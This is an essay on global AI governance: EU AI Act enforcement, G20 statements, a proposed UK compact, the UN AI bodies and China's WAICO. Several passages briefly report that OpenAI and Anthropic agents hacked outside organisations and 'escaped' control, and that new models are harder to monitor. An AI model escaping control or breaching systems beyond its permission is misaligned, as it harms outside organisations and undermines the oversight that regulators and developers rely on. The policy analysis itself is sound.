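The EU's treaties do not mention AI, so the EU based its AI Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market. The Act applies to foreign companies that offer their products in Europe. Its rules most relevant to catastrophic risk concern general-purpose AI models, the legal term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among its examples of these risks.

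These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now enforces them through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as a sequence of increasingly severe steps.

| Power | What it allows | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demanding documents on how a company trained and tested a model | Requests to more than 30 companies |
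| Evaluation | Testing a model, or having outside experts test it, with access to source code if necessary | None |
| Corrective measures | Requiring a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because it is higher than 3% of their turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. For the gravest risks, the power to remove a model matters more than the fines, because the Commission can use it before anyone is harmed.

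Earlier in the year the Commission had to rely on AI companies' voluntary cooperation for access to their models. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes plans for officials to visit San Francisco in May to learn about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and request access for the EU. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had approached the Commission about its own model, while cooperation with Anthropic proved more difficult.

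The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models got extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies before the AI Office and had found it very cooperative until then.

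OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer more questions because their agents hacked outside organisations during the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc reports that formal investigations might not open until January.

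Much depends on the Act's research exemption, which could cover both incidents. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings under which the Act would apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The paper also covers objections based on the research exemption and other provisions. The people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose account Stanciuc summarises, suggested that the Commission could avoid the problem by treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly, since the Act does require them to assess risks.

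If that argument fails, the gap is large. A company could run its most capable model internally for months, perhaps to help develop the next one, before the Act had much effect. The summer's incidents suggest that a model can do damage during this period. The EU would then regulate dangerous models only after the company had decided they were safe enough to sell.

Developers also generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The extra time has limited effect because companies have replaced most of their leading models since August 2025.

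For now the AI Office prefers persuasion. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes informal compliance talks as "a first tool of choice". Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply, and those that don't sign can expect more questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not.

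### A law that delayed rules and centralised power

In July 2026, a week before the enforcement powers took effect, the EU amended the Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, granting credit or running critical infrastructure. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

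The same law gave the Commission more power. The Commission's AI Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is also the only supervisor of AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. It can carry out inspections and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover while an infringement continues. A company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion could owe up to €5 million a day.

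Centralising supervision avoids a weakness of the EU's privacy law, its reliance on national authorities. Ireland supervises many of the large American companies because they have their European headquarters there, and critics have long accused it of being slow. Christoph thinks the split between 27 national systems has held back enforcement in general.

The legislation entered into force about eight months after the Commission proposed it. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records a vote of 423 to 57 in the European Parliament. No crisis forced governments to accept the legislation. They had already given the EU power over the single market, so they were only moving tasks from national regulators to the EU.

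Handing over power was also easier because most of the companies affected are foreign. Few European governments have a leading AI developer to protect. Those with promising companies were more hesitant in 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT. In a global body, by contrast, the United States and China would be giving up authority over their own most valuable companies.

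### Whether the AI Office has enough people

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom only 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the safety unit at over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. If the 72 people Soares counts in these two teams examined only the companies that received requests in August, there would be at most about 2.4 of them per company.

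The ECB started with roughly 1,000 supervisory staff for its 120 banks, about eight per bank, and had help from national supervisors. Banks are more complicated than AI companies in some ways, but AI companies release new products every few months that nobody fully understands.

The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the AI Office in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a European policy organisation, which recommends at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Funding is part of the problem, because the new posts depend on the EU budget, whereas banks pay the ECB a yearly fee for their supervision and the largest platforms pay one to the Commission.

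A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel's advice helps, but part-time advisers cannot replace staff who follow one company closely. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties rest on what companies say about themselves, and the EU should develop the capacity to check those claims. With its present staff, the AI Office can probably scrutinise two or three developers properly. That may be enough to cover the most dangerous models for a year or two, if it chooses the right developers.

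### Platforms and American retaliation

The EU has a longer record of regulating platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. It opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023.

Two years later the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" badges, which anyone could buy, and for restricting access to advertising records and public data. X asked the EU's General Court to overturn the fine. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the infringements in July 2026. The EU called the plan an important step in the right direction, according to Boursorama's *L'UE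 accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X was therefore changing its service while disputing the fine, a better result than Ofcom got from 4chan.

The American government treated the fine as an attack on American business. Later in December 2025 it banned five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the DSA. It also threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Spotify and Mistral among others. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the United States will join X's side in court.

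Despite these threats, the Commission announced a fine of €890 million on Google in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Soares reports that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". By comparison, Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A market of about 450 million people can withstand pressure that a single country often cannot, which is one of the best practical arguments for pooling authority.

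The threats may still have made the Commission more cautious, but outsiders can't easily see which cases it decided not to open. EU members also rely on the United States for much of their defence, so an American president can threaten to withhold military support as well as to impose tariffs.

Grok, the chatbot built into X, is the harder test. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The AI Act has banned tools for making such images since 2 December 2026, but Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess its risks. If the EU cannot effectively combat child abuse images, which almost everyone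 condemns, it will struggle with more disputed harms.

Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, says the Commission is increasingly testing platforms' own risk assessments, especially on children's safety and addictive design. The article comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose chief executive was among the five people banned from the United States, so it is not a neutral source. It is still relevant because the AI Office will also have to check risk assessments.

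Slow enforcement is a bigger problem for AI than for platforms. X was much the same service after two years of investigation, whereas an AI developer would probably have replaced the model under investigation several times. The AI Office's procedure also takes time. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules for imposing fines, under which a company can see the evidence and reply to preliminary findings. These protections are reasonable but suit a regulator that punishes past conduct better than one that has to stop a dangerous release within a week.

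### The Brussels effect and where it stops

European rules often change how companies behave outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies do not want to lose the EU's many well-off consumers, and EU officials are able to write and enforce detailed rules. If a company also finds it cheaper to make one product than two, it may follow the European rule everywhere. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide in 2023.

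Suppose a company sells €100 million of its product in Europe and €300 million elsewhere, and that a European rule costs 5% of sales wherever the company follows it. Following the rule everywhere would cost €20 million, and following it only in Europe would cost €5 million plus the cost of maintaining a separate version. If a separate version costs €25 million, the company will apply the rule worldwide. If it costs €1 million, only Europeans will get the safer product. If complying costs more than the company earns in Europe, it will leave the European market.

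For AI, the effect should be strongest for rules about training. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies would want to do it twice. A rule that made them remove material about pathogens from the training data would therefore probably protect people everywhere. A rule about what a chatbot may answer would have less influence abroad, because a company can add a filter for European users alone.

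Companies can also withhold products from the EU. In 2024 Apple delayed its new AI features there and Meta held back a model that could interpret images, both blaming European regulation. Whether a company withholds a model or the AI Office orders it off the market, people elsewhere can still use it to attack European hospitals. Keeping a model off the EU market therefore protects Europeans well against a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but hardly at all against an engineered pathogen.

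The EU has little influence over a foreign military laboratory or a company that releases open weights and expects no income from Europe. The carbon border levy has a similar weakness, since it does not apply to steel used in the country that made it. American chip controls can affect development itself, because a developer needs chips before it has anything to sell.

Commission officials do not seem to think market power is enough. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the American midterm elections in November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

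### Where the members keep the last word

The EU treaties leave national security solely to each member state, so the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. A French military AI system could be among the most dangerous in Europe, and the AI Office would have no authority over it. Member states also license their own exports of sensitive technology. Europe's greatest influence over AI development probably comes from ASML's chipmaking machines, and the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides whether ASML may export them.

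National courts do not fully accept the primacy of EU law either. In 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds under a programme called the PSPP, eventually spending more than €2 trillion. Some Germans argued that the ECB had exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice approved the programme in 2018, but in its PSPP judgment of May 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling. It called the European court's reasoning incomprehensible and held that both that court and the ECB had exceeded the powers the member states had given them. It ruled that Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed within three months that the purchases were proportionate.

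The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament said it was satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission began legal action against Germany in 2021 and dropped it within months, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law. Nobody settled which court has the final word. The Court of Justice says it does, while the German court says the EU has only the powers Germany gave it and that German judges can check whether it has exceeded them. Germany has therefore kept its sovereignty, if sovereignty is defined as a claim to final legal authority.

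The arrangement works because both sides usually avoid having to settle the question. It would be more fragile in a global safety agency. If the American Supreme Court ruled that the agency had exceeded its powers, American companies could resume whatever the agency had prohibited, and the agency could not withhold subsidies in response.

Members can also leave. Britain, which had already stayed out of the euro and the common supervision of banks, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020. It regained the legal right to write its own rules, but a British AI company that wants European customers still has to follow the AI Act, and Britain no longer has a vote on EU rules. No other member has left. The treaty provides for two years between notice and departure unless the parties agree otherwise. That is enough time to rearrange trade, but the same period might also allow a country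 planning to abandon a safety agreement to build what the agreement prohibits.

### Which conditions could recur worldwide

A frightening crisis could happen again. The euro crisis quickly led to a common supervisor because governments already had a suitable institution and a treaty clause that let them use it. Governments could prepare for an AI or biological emergency in the same way, by agreeing now on a small technical agency and a procedure for expanding its powers by unanimous vote. They would give up little sovereignty today, so this is more realistic than asking for a strong agency before any disaster. It would not help if the first disaster were too large to recover from.

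The exchange between Spain and Germany could also have a global equivalent, such as Belfield's proposal to make chip exports conditional on inspections. But such a bargain works best with countries that need something from others, and the United States and China need the least.

Other conditions would be much harder to repeat. Direct effect requires judges who will rule against their own government, and the EU demands independent courts and democratic elections from countries that apply to join. A global body with the same requirements would exclude China. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) argue in the *Online appendix to “A Theory of International Organization”* that a sense of community helps organisations take on new areas of policy. Europeans had a stronger sense of community than the world does, even if Grimm was right that they are not one people.

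The United States also protected Western Europe. Its troops and nuclear weapons made it safe for France to let West Germany recover, and neither country had to worry much that sharing coal mines would leave it defenceless. Nobody could give the United States and China such assurance about each other. The EU also has no member that dominates the rest as those two countries dominate AI. Germany, the largest, has less than a fifth of the EU's population.

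Expanding the EU's own system is easier to imagine than copying it worldwide. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already apply most single-market law without being EU members, and other democracies could in principle accept the AI Office's evaluations or help staff them. But Norway has no vote on the laws it adopts, and few governments with AI companies of their own would accept those terms.

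## Whether forums without legal force change what states do: the G20 and the UN's AI bodies

Governments that would never accept a foreign regulator still sign summit statements that no court can enforce. They often spend weeks arguing over the wording, which suggests it has some effect. The G20 has made enough promises since 2008 to test whether such statements change what states do. The UN's AI bodies are too new for that test, so the evidence about them has to come mostly from older cases.

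### How the G20 works

The G20 has no founding treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. Its finance ministers began meeting in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and national leaders held their first summit in November 2008, while banks were failing. Its members, nineteen countries and the EU, admitted the African Union in 2023.

A different country holds the G20 presidency each year. That country hosts the meetings, sets the agenda, invites guests and writes the first drafts, so it can leave out a subject it dislikes. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cites sources who say that the United States hollowed out the agenda after taking over the presidency for 2026.

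G20 members decide by consensus, but no written rule defines it, and presidencies have interpreted it differently. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and told South Africa that there could be no consensus without it. The leaders who attended adopted a declaration anyway. In September 2026, when finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, with the United States in the chair, China objected to four paragraphs of their text. The United States published it as the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2026), with a footnote recording the objection. According to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026), China disliked the language on trade imbalances and debt. The United States and China could not stop other members from publishing these texts, but they did not have to follow the recommendations.

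The G20 depends on other bodies to write detailed rules and on national governments to adopt them. In 2009 its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. For tax rules, they rely on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries. Neither body can impose rules on its members.

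### From a summit promise to bank law

At their September 2009 summit in Pittsburgh, G20 leaders promised new international rules on bank capital by the end of 2010. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs its losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors set up in 1974, wrote the rules, known as Basel III. G20 leaders endorsed them in November 2010.

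The old rules required a bank to hold shareholders' equity, the most reliable kind of capital, worth at least 2% of its risk-adjusted assets. Basel III raised the minimum to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that dips into the buffer has to limit its dividends and bonuses. Suppose a bank with risk-adjusted assets of €100 billion loses €3 billion. If it started with €2 billion of equity, it would be insolvent, but if it started with €7 billion, it would have €4 billion left.

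Basel III has no legal force. The EU passed it into law in June 2013, American regulators adopted their version a month later, and within about five years of the agreement every member of the Basel Committee had put the main capital rules into force. On the Committee's figures, the average equity ratio of the largest international banks rose from about 7% in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. Some of that increase would have happened without the G20, because governments had just paid for bank rescues and investors wanted safer banks. But a country that acted alone would have put its banks at a disadvantage, and the common rules removed much of that disadvantage.

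The agreement weakened as the crisis faded. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's version "materially non-compliant", partly because it was lenient on loans to small companies, and the EU suffered no penalty. The Committee agreed on the final parts of Basel III in 2017. In 2023 American regulators proposed a version of them that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, then retreated after the banks campaigned against it. Almost nine years after the 2017 agreement, ministers were still updating one another on how they would implement it, according to the Asheville statement.

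Basel III, like the earlier Basel agreements, is soft law, but governments also had a good reason to follow it that most summit promises lack. Their banks need permission from local supervisors to work in London or New York, the two most important financial centres. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on common capital rules and made clear that they might apply them to foreign banks. Other countries, including Japan, accepted the first Basel agreement the next year.

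### The minimum tax and the American exemption

More than 130 countries agreed in October 2021 that multinational corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. The OECD ran the talks for the G20, whose leaders endorsed the deal in Rome that month.

Governments can enforce the 15% minimum tax without a treaty. Suppose a German company earns €100 million through a subsidiary in a country that taxes it at 5%. The subsidiary pays €5 million there, and Germany collects the missing €10 million. The low-tax country then has good reason to raise its own rate, since the company will pay €15 million in any case. If the parent company's home country does not collect the missing tax, other countries where the group operates can. A government that stays out therefore gives away revenue without attracting much business.

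This is close to the self-enforcing agreement that Barrett describes. EU members and several dozen other countries, including Britain and Japan, introduced the tax from 2024 onwards.

The United States never did. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the country. Congress then considered raising taxes on investors from countries that charged American companies the extra tax. In June the other members of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, agreed to exempt those companies, and Congress dropped the idea. In January 2026 the wider group of about 147 countries accepted the exemption.

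Countries can still apply a 15% minimum tax to the profits that American companies earn within their borders, and the United States has its own minimum taxes, which work differently. But foreign governments gave up the power to collect tax that an American company had avoided elsewhere. A tax haven can now charge an American subsidiary 5% without Germany collecting the other 10%.

Trade penalties could not have produced this result against a country as large as the United States, and in the end a tax penalty could not either. National laws passed under the deal still raised taxes on European, Japanese and Korean companies, which is more than most sceptics of the G20 would have predicted. The deal held until the United States, the G20's most powerful member, threatened to retaliate.

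### What a compliance score measures

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep the commitments they make at summits. It selects around twenty commitments from each summit, out of what is often more than a hundred. A member scores +1 for keeping a commitment, 0 for partial or unfinished work and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The group then converts the average into a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%. Since 2008 the average has been roughly 70%.

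Members can score 70%, which corresponds to an average of 0.4, by fully keeping 70% of their promises and ignoring the rest, or by fully keeping only 40% and partly keeping the rest. A government that started work on every promise but finished none would score 50%.

A more serious problem is that the score does not show what members would have done without the summit. Suppose leaders make eight easy promises, which they would keep 90% of the time anyway, and two hard ones, which they would otherwise keep 10% of the time. If the summit raises the rate for the hard promises to 60%, members keep 84% of all ten. If leaders drop the hard promises, members keep 90% of the remaining eight, but the summit achieves nothing. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued similarly in 1996 that states often comply with a treaty because it requires little more than they already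 meant to do.

Comparing two promises from the same summit gives better evidence. In Pittsburgh, leaders also promised to phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term", but they did not define "inefficient" or set a date. Worldwide subsidies for fossil fuel consumers reached a record of more than $1 trillion in 2022, after energy prices jumped. The bank promise had a deadline, a committee ready to turn it into numerical rules, and national supervisors with power over banks. Nobody had a similar role for subsidies, and ending them would have made fuel more expensive for voters.

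### The Carolina Principles

The G20 took up AI as early as June 2019, when leaders at the Osaka summit, including Donald Trump, welcomed a set of principles drawn from an OECD recommendation issued a month earlier. The principles call for AI that respects human rights, is transparent and safe, and has people accountable for it. At the Johannesburg summit six years later, Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not attend.

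The United States made AI a main subject of its G20 presidency. Innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, with the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia among the guests. Stan reports that Canada intended to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The ministers agreed on a general statement and a set of principles for new technologies.

The G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) asks each member to set its own policy and "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", though the same sentence allows for "engagement in international discussions". The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* has three parts, which cover research, bringing products to market, and adoption. It asks governments to apply existing rules for each industry where appropriate, and to write new rules only for problems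 that existing ones can't handle. It also asks regulators to consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late.

The AI principles that the United States agreed with G20 members favour existing regulators but do not rule out new ones. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, incorrectly states that the principles call for countries to avoid creating new AI regulators. The Americans had pressed for that, so the other members seem to have softened the American position before accepting it.

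The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all G20 nations had endorsed the principles. The documents were issued in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which may be a smaller group, because Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. China, Russia and the EU did agree.

They could all agree because the sentence on sovereignty lets each of them carry on as before. The EU can enforce its AI Act, China can license chatbots and the United States can leave its companies alone. All three are developing their own policies, which is all the promise requires, so they should score very well on compliance.

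The documents barely address catastrophic risk. They mention security, trustworthiness and protecting people from risks in general terms, but not loss of control, AI-assisted biological weapons or incident reporting. According to The Star, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advised governments at the meeting to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. This is sensible for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but when the first incident could kill millions of people, it means regulating too late.

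National sovereignty over AI also gives some members more power than others. In June the United States temporarily barred foreigners, including those from allied countries, from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, which it could do because Anthropic is American. Most members have no comparable company to control, and their authority over AI covers little more than how their residents use foreign products.

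As of early December 2026, G20 leaders have not yet considered the principles. The American government plans to ask them to adopt the principles at their next summit. It is set for 14 and 15 December at a resort owned by Trump's family (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*).

Finance ministers may do more about AI than innovation ministers, though they discuss it less. Stan reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) told the finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The Asheville statement looks forward to an FSB paper on sound practices for using AI in finance. Bank supervisors could turn such a paper into requirements fairly quickly, because they already inspect banks and can fine them. In most G20 countries, no supervisor has equivalent power over AI developers.

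### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency for 2027 and wants to use it very differently. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented Britain as an honest broker between countries that disagree (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails", which the table compares with the documents from Chapel Hill. The last column gives invented examples of what a checkable promise might look like.

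| Guardrail | Closest language from Chapel Hill | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | "Human-centric" innovation and adoption | Developers prove twice a year that they can shut down all their agents within an hour |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | None | Developers tell affected governments about serious incidents within 72 hours |
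| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Supervised real-world testing and voluntary industry standards | A public institute tests each leading model before release |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | "Secure and trustworthy" AI in public services | Developers verify the identity of anyone using a model's advanced biological skills |

Burnham's wording of the guardrails contains no numbers, dates or definitions, so they are closer to the promise on fossil fuel subsidies than to the promise on bank capital. That could change, because the Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute, Britain's government body for testing AI models, will publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. The institute could do for AI part of what the Basel Committee did for banks, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other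 countries.

Incident reporting is probably the most promising of the four. A government that hears about an incident in another country can protect its own networks, and it loses little by reporting its own incidents. A duty to warn the owners of the German wiki, for example, would have placed almost no burden on OpenAI. Companies would still be reluctant to report incidents because of the embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit.

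Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles to agreement. Its headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that Britain could gather the countries that accept strong guardrails and publish their agreement without the rest. But if the United States or China stayed out, the compact would cover far fewer of the models that worry Burnham.

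### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. The UN chose the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel.

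The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from the science of AI to jobs and human rights. In the United Nations (2026) press release, the panel warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. It also says that policymakers need good evidence to make rules for AI, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for it. Bengio added that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. The first full report is due in 2027.

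The obvious comparison for the UN's AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which published its first report in 1990, two years before governments signed a climate convention. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The AI panel's members don't answer to any government, so they can work faster and write more bluntly, but governments can also disown their findings more easily.

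The AI panel also has less access to evidence than climate scientists, who can measure temperatures and emissions themselves. Much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to a few companies, and the panel has no power to demand it. Its members can study published models and read what developers choose to disclose, but companies may keep their most capable systems internal for months.

### The Global Dialogue and the military exclusion

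Governments heard the panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Every UN member could take part on equal terms. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's agency for digital technologies, argues that this corrects an imbalance in which the countries most exposed to AI's effects have had the least say in its rules. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the meeting, hoped it would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the signing of the UN Charter there in 1945.

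No government took on a binding duty at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, lists Secretary-General António Guterres's four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that a second meeting will follow in New York in May 2027. More than 500 of the written submissions had asked for the process to continue, which is some evidence that people found it useful, though people who send submissions tend to favour the process.

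The over 1,500 submissions to the UN are more informative about what a future bargain might contain. According to ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and data) first. Most other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. Many poorer countries seem to worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about a catastrophe. If so, they might accept safety rules in return for access to models and chips, but only the United States, China and a few other countries could offer them much.

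Military AI falls outside the Dialogue's mandate, and the General Assembly passes separate resolutions on it. The exclusion made it easier to get the great powers to take part, since none of them wants 193 countries discussing its weapons. But it also means the Dialogue doesn't cover the setting in which states have the strongest reasons to cut corners on safety and hide what they are doing. A model that writes software for a bank can also find weaknesses in an enemy's power grid, so a purely civilian discussion covers the technology but not some of its most dangerous uses. The EU's AI Act also excludes military AI.

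### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has proposed its own intergovernmental organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) reports that more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July. The United States has not signed.

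The organisation is not yet fully operational. Its founding agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of 38 founding members to approve it.

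According to Magliveras's (2026) analysis of the agreement, WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI products with countries that can supply them, help members build skills, and align their rules and technical standards. Members will pay yearly contributions, and companies and individuals can also give money if the governing council approves. A country can leave with a year's notice.

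The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26 countries, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. The council could therefore decide over a member's objection, which the G20's consensus rule is meant to prevent. If only three countries had ratified, two could hold a meeting, and both would have to agree.

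Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding rules without another treaty. This seems optimistic for safety rules, because the organisation has no inspectors and most of its members have no leading AI developer to restrain. WAICO is better suited to spreading Chinese models and technical standards. That could matter a great deal in the long run, because a country that builds its ministries and hospitals around one supplier's standards will find it expensive to switch. Guterres attended the signing and, in a speech the next day, welcomed WAICO as a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

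A G20 compact led by Britain, a UN dialogue and a Chinese organisation could complement one another, as Keohane and Victor hope institutions will in climate policy. They could also let each great power choose the forum it finds most comfortable. Only the UN's Global Dialogue is open to every country by right, and it has the least decision-making power of the three.

### Whether forums prepare binding rules or replace them

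UN declarations with no legal force can lead to binding treaties. In 1963 the General Assembly adopted such a declaration on outer space, and four years later the United States, the Soviet Union and others signed a treaty containing many of the same principles. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 took longer, as governments did not turn it into binding treaties until 1966, and those took effect in 1976. Magliveras therefore goes too far when he writes that the UN's AI initiatives "cannot lead to hard law", though he may be right that, for now, nobody there is discussing a treaty.

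Soft law on AI has already shaped hard law. The EU based its AI Act's definition of an AI system closely on the OECD's. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, did the same in an AI convention it opened for signature in September 2024. *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) describes the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI, but Magliveras noted in August 2026 that no state had yet ratified it. A shared definition is a modest achievement, but it makes it easier for governments to combine their rules later.

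Forests are the best example of non-binding talks that have not led to a treaty. At the Rio summit in 1992, rich countries wanted a forest treaty, and several countries with large forests refused. The governments settled for a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. After more than thirty years of meetings, there is still no global forest treaty. It is hard to tell from outside whether the talks relieved the pressure for one or a treaty was never possible.

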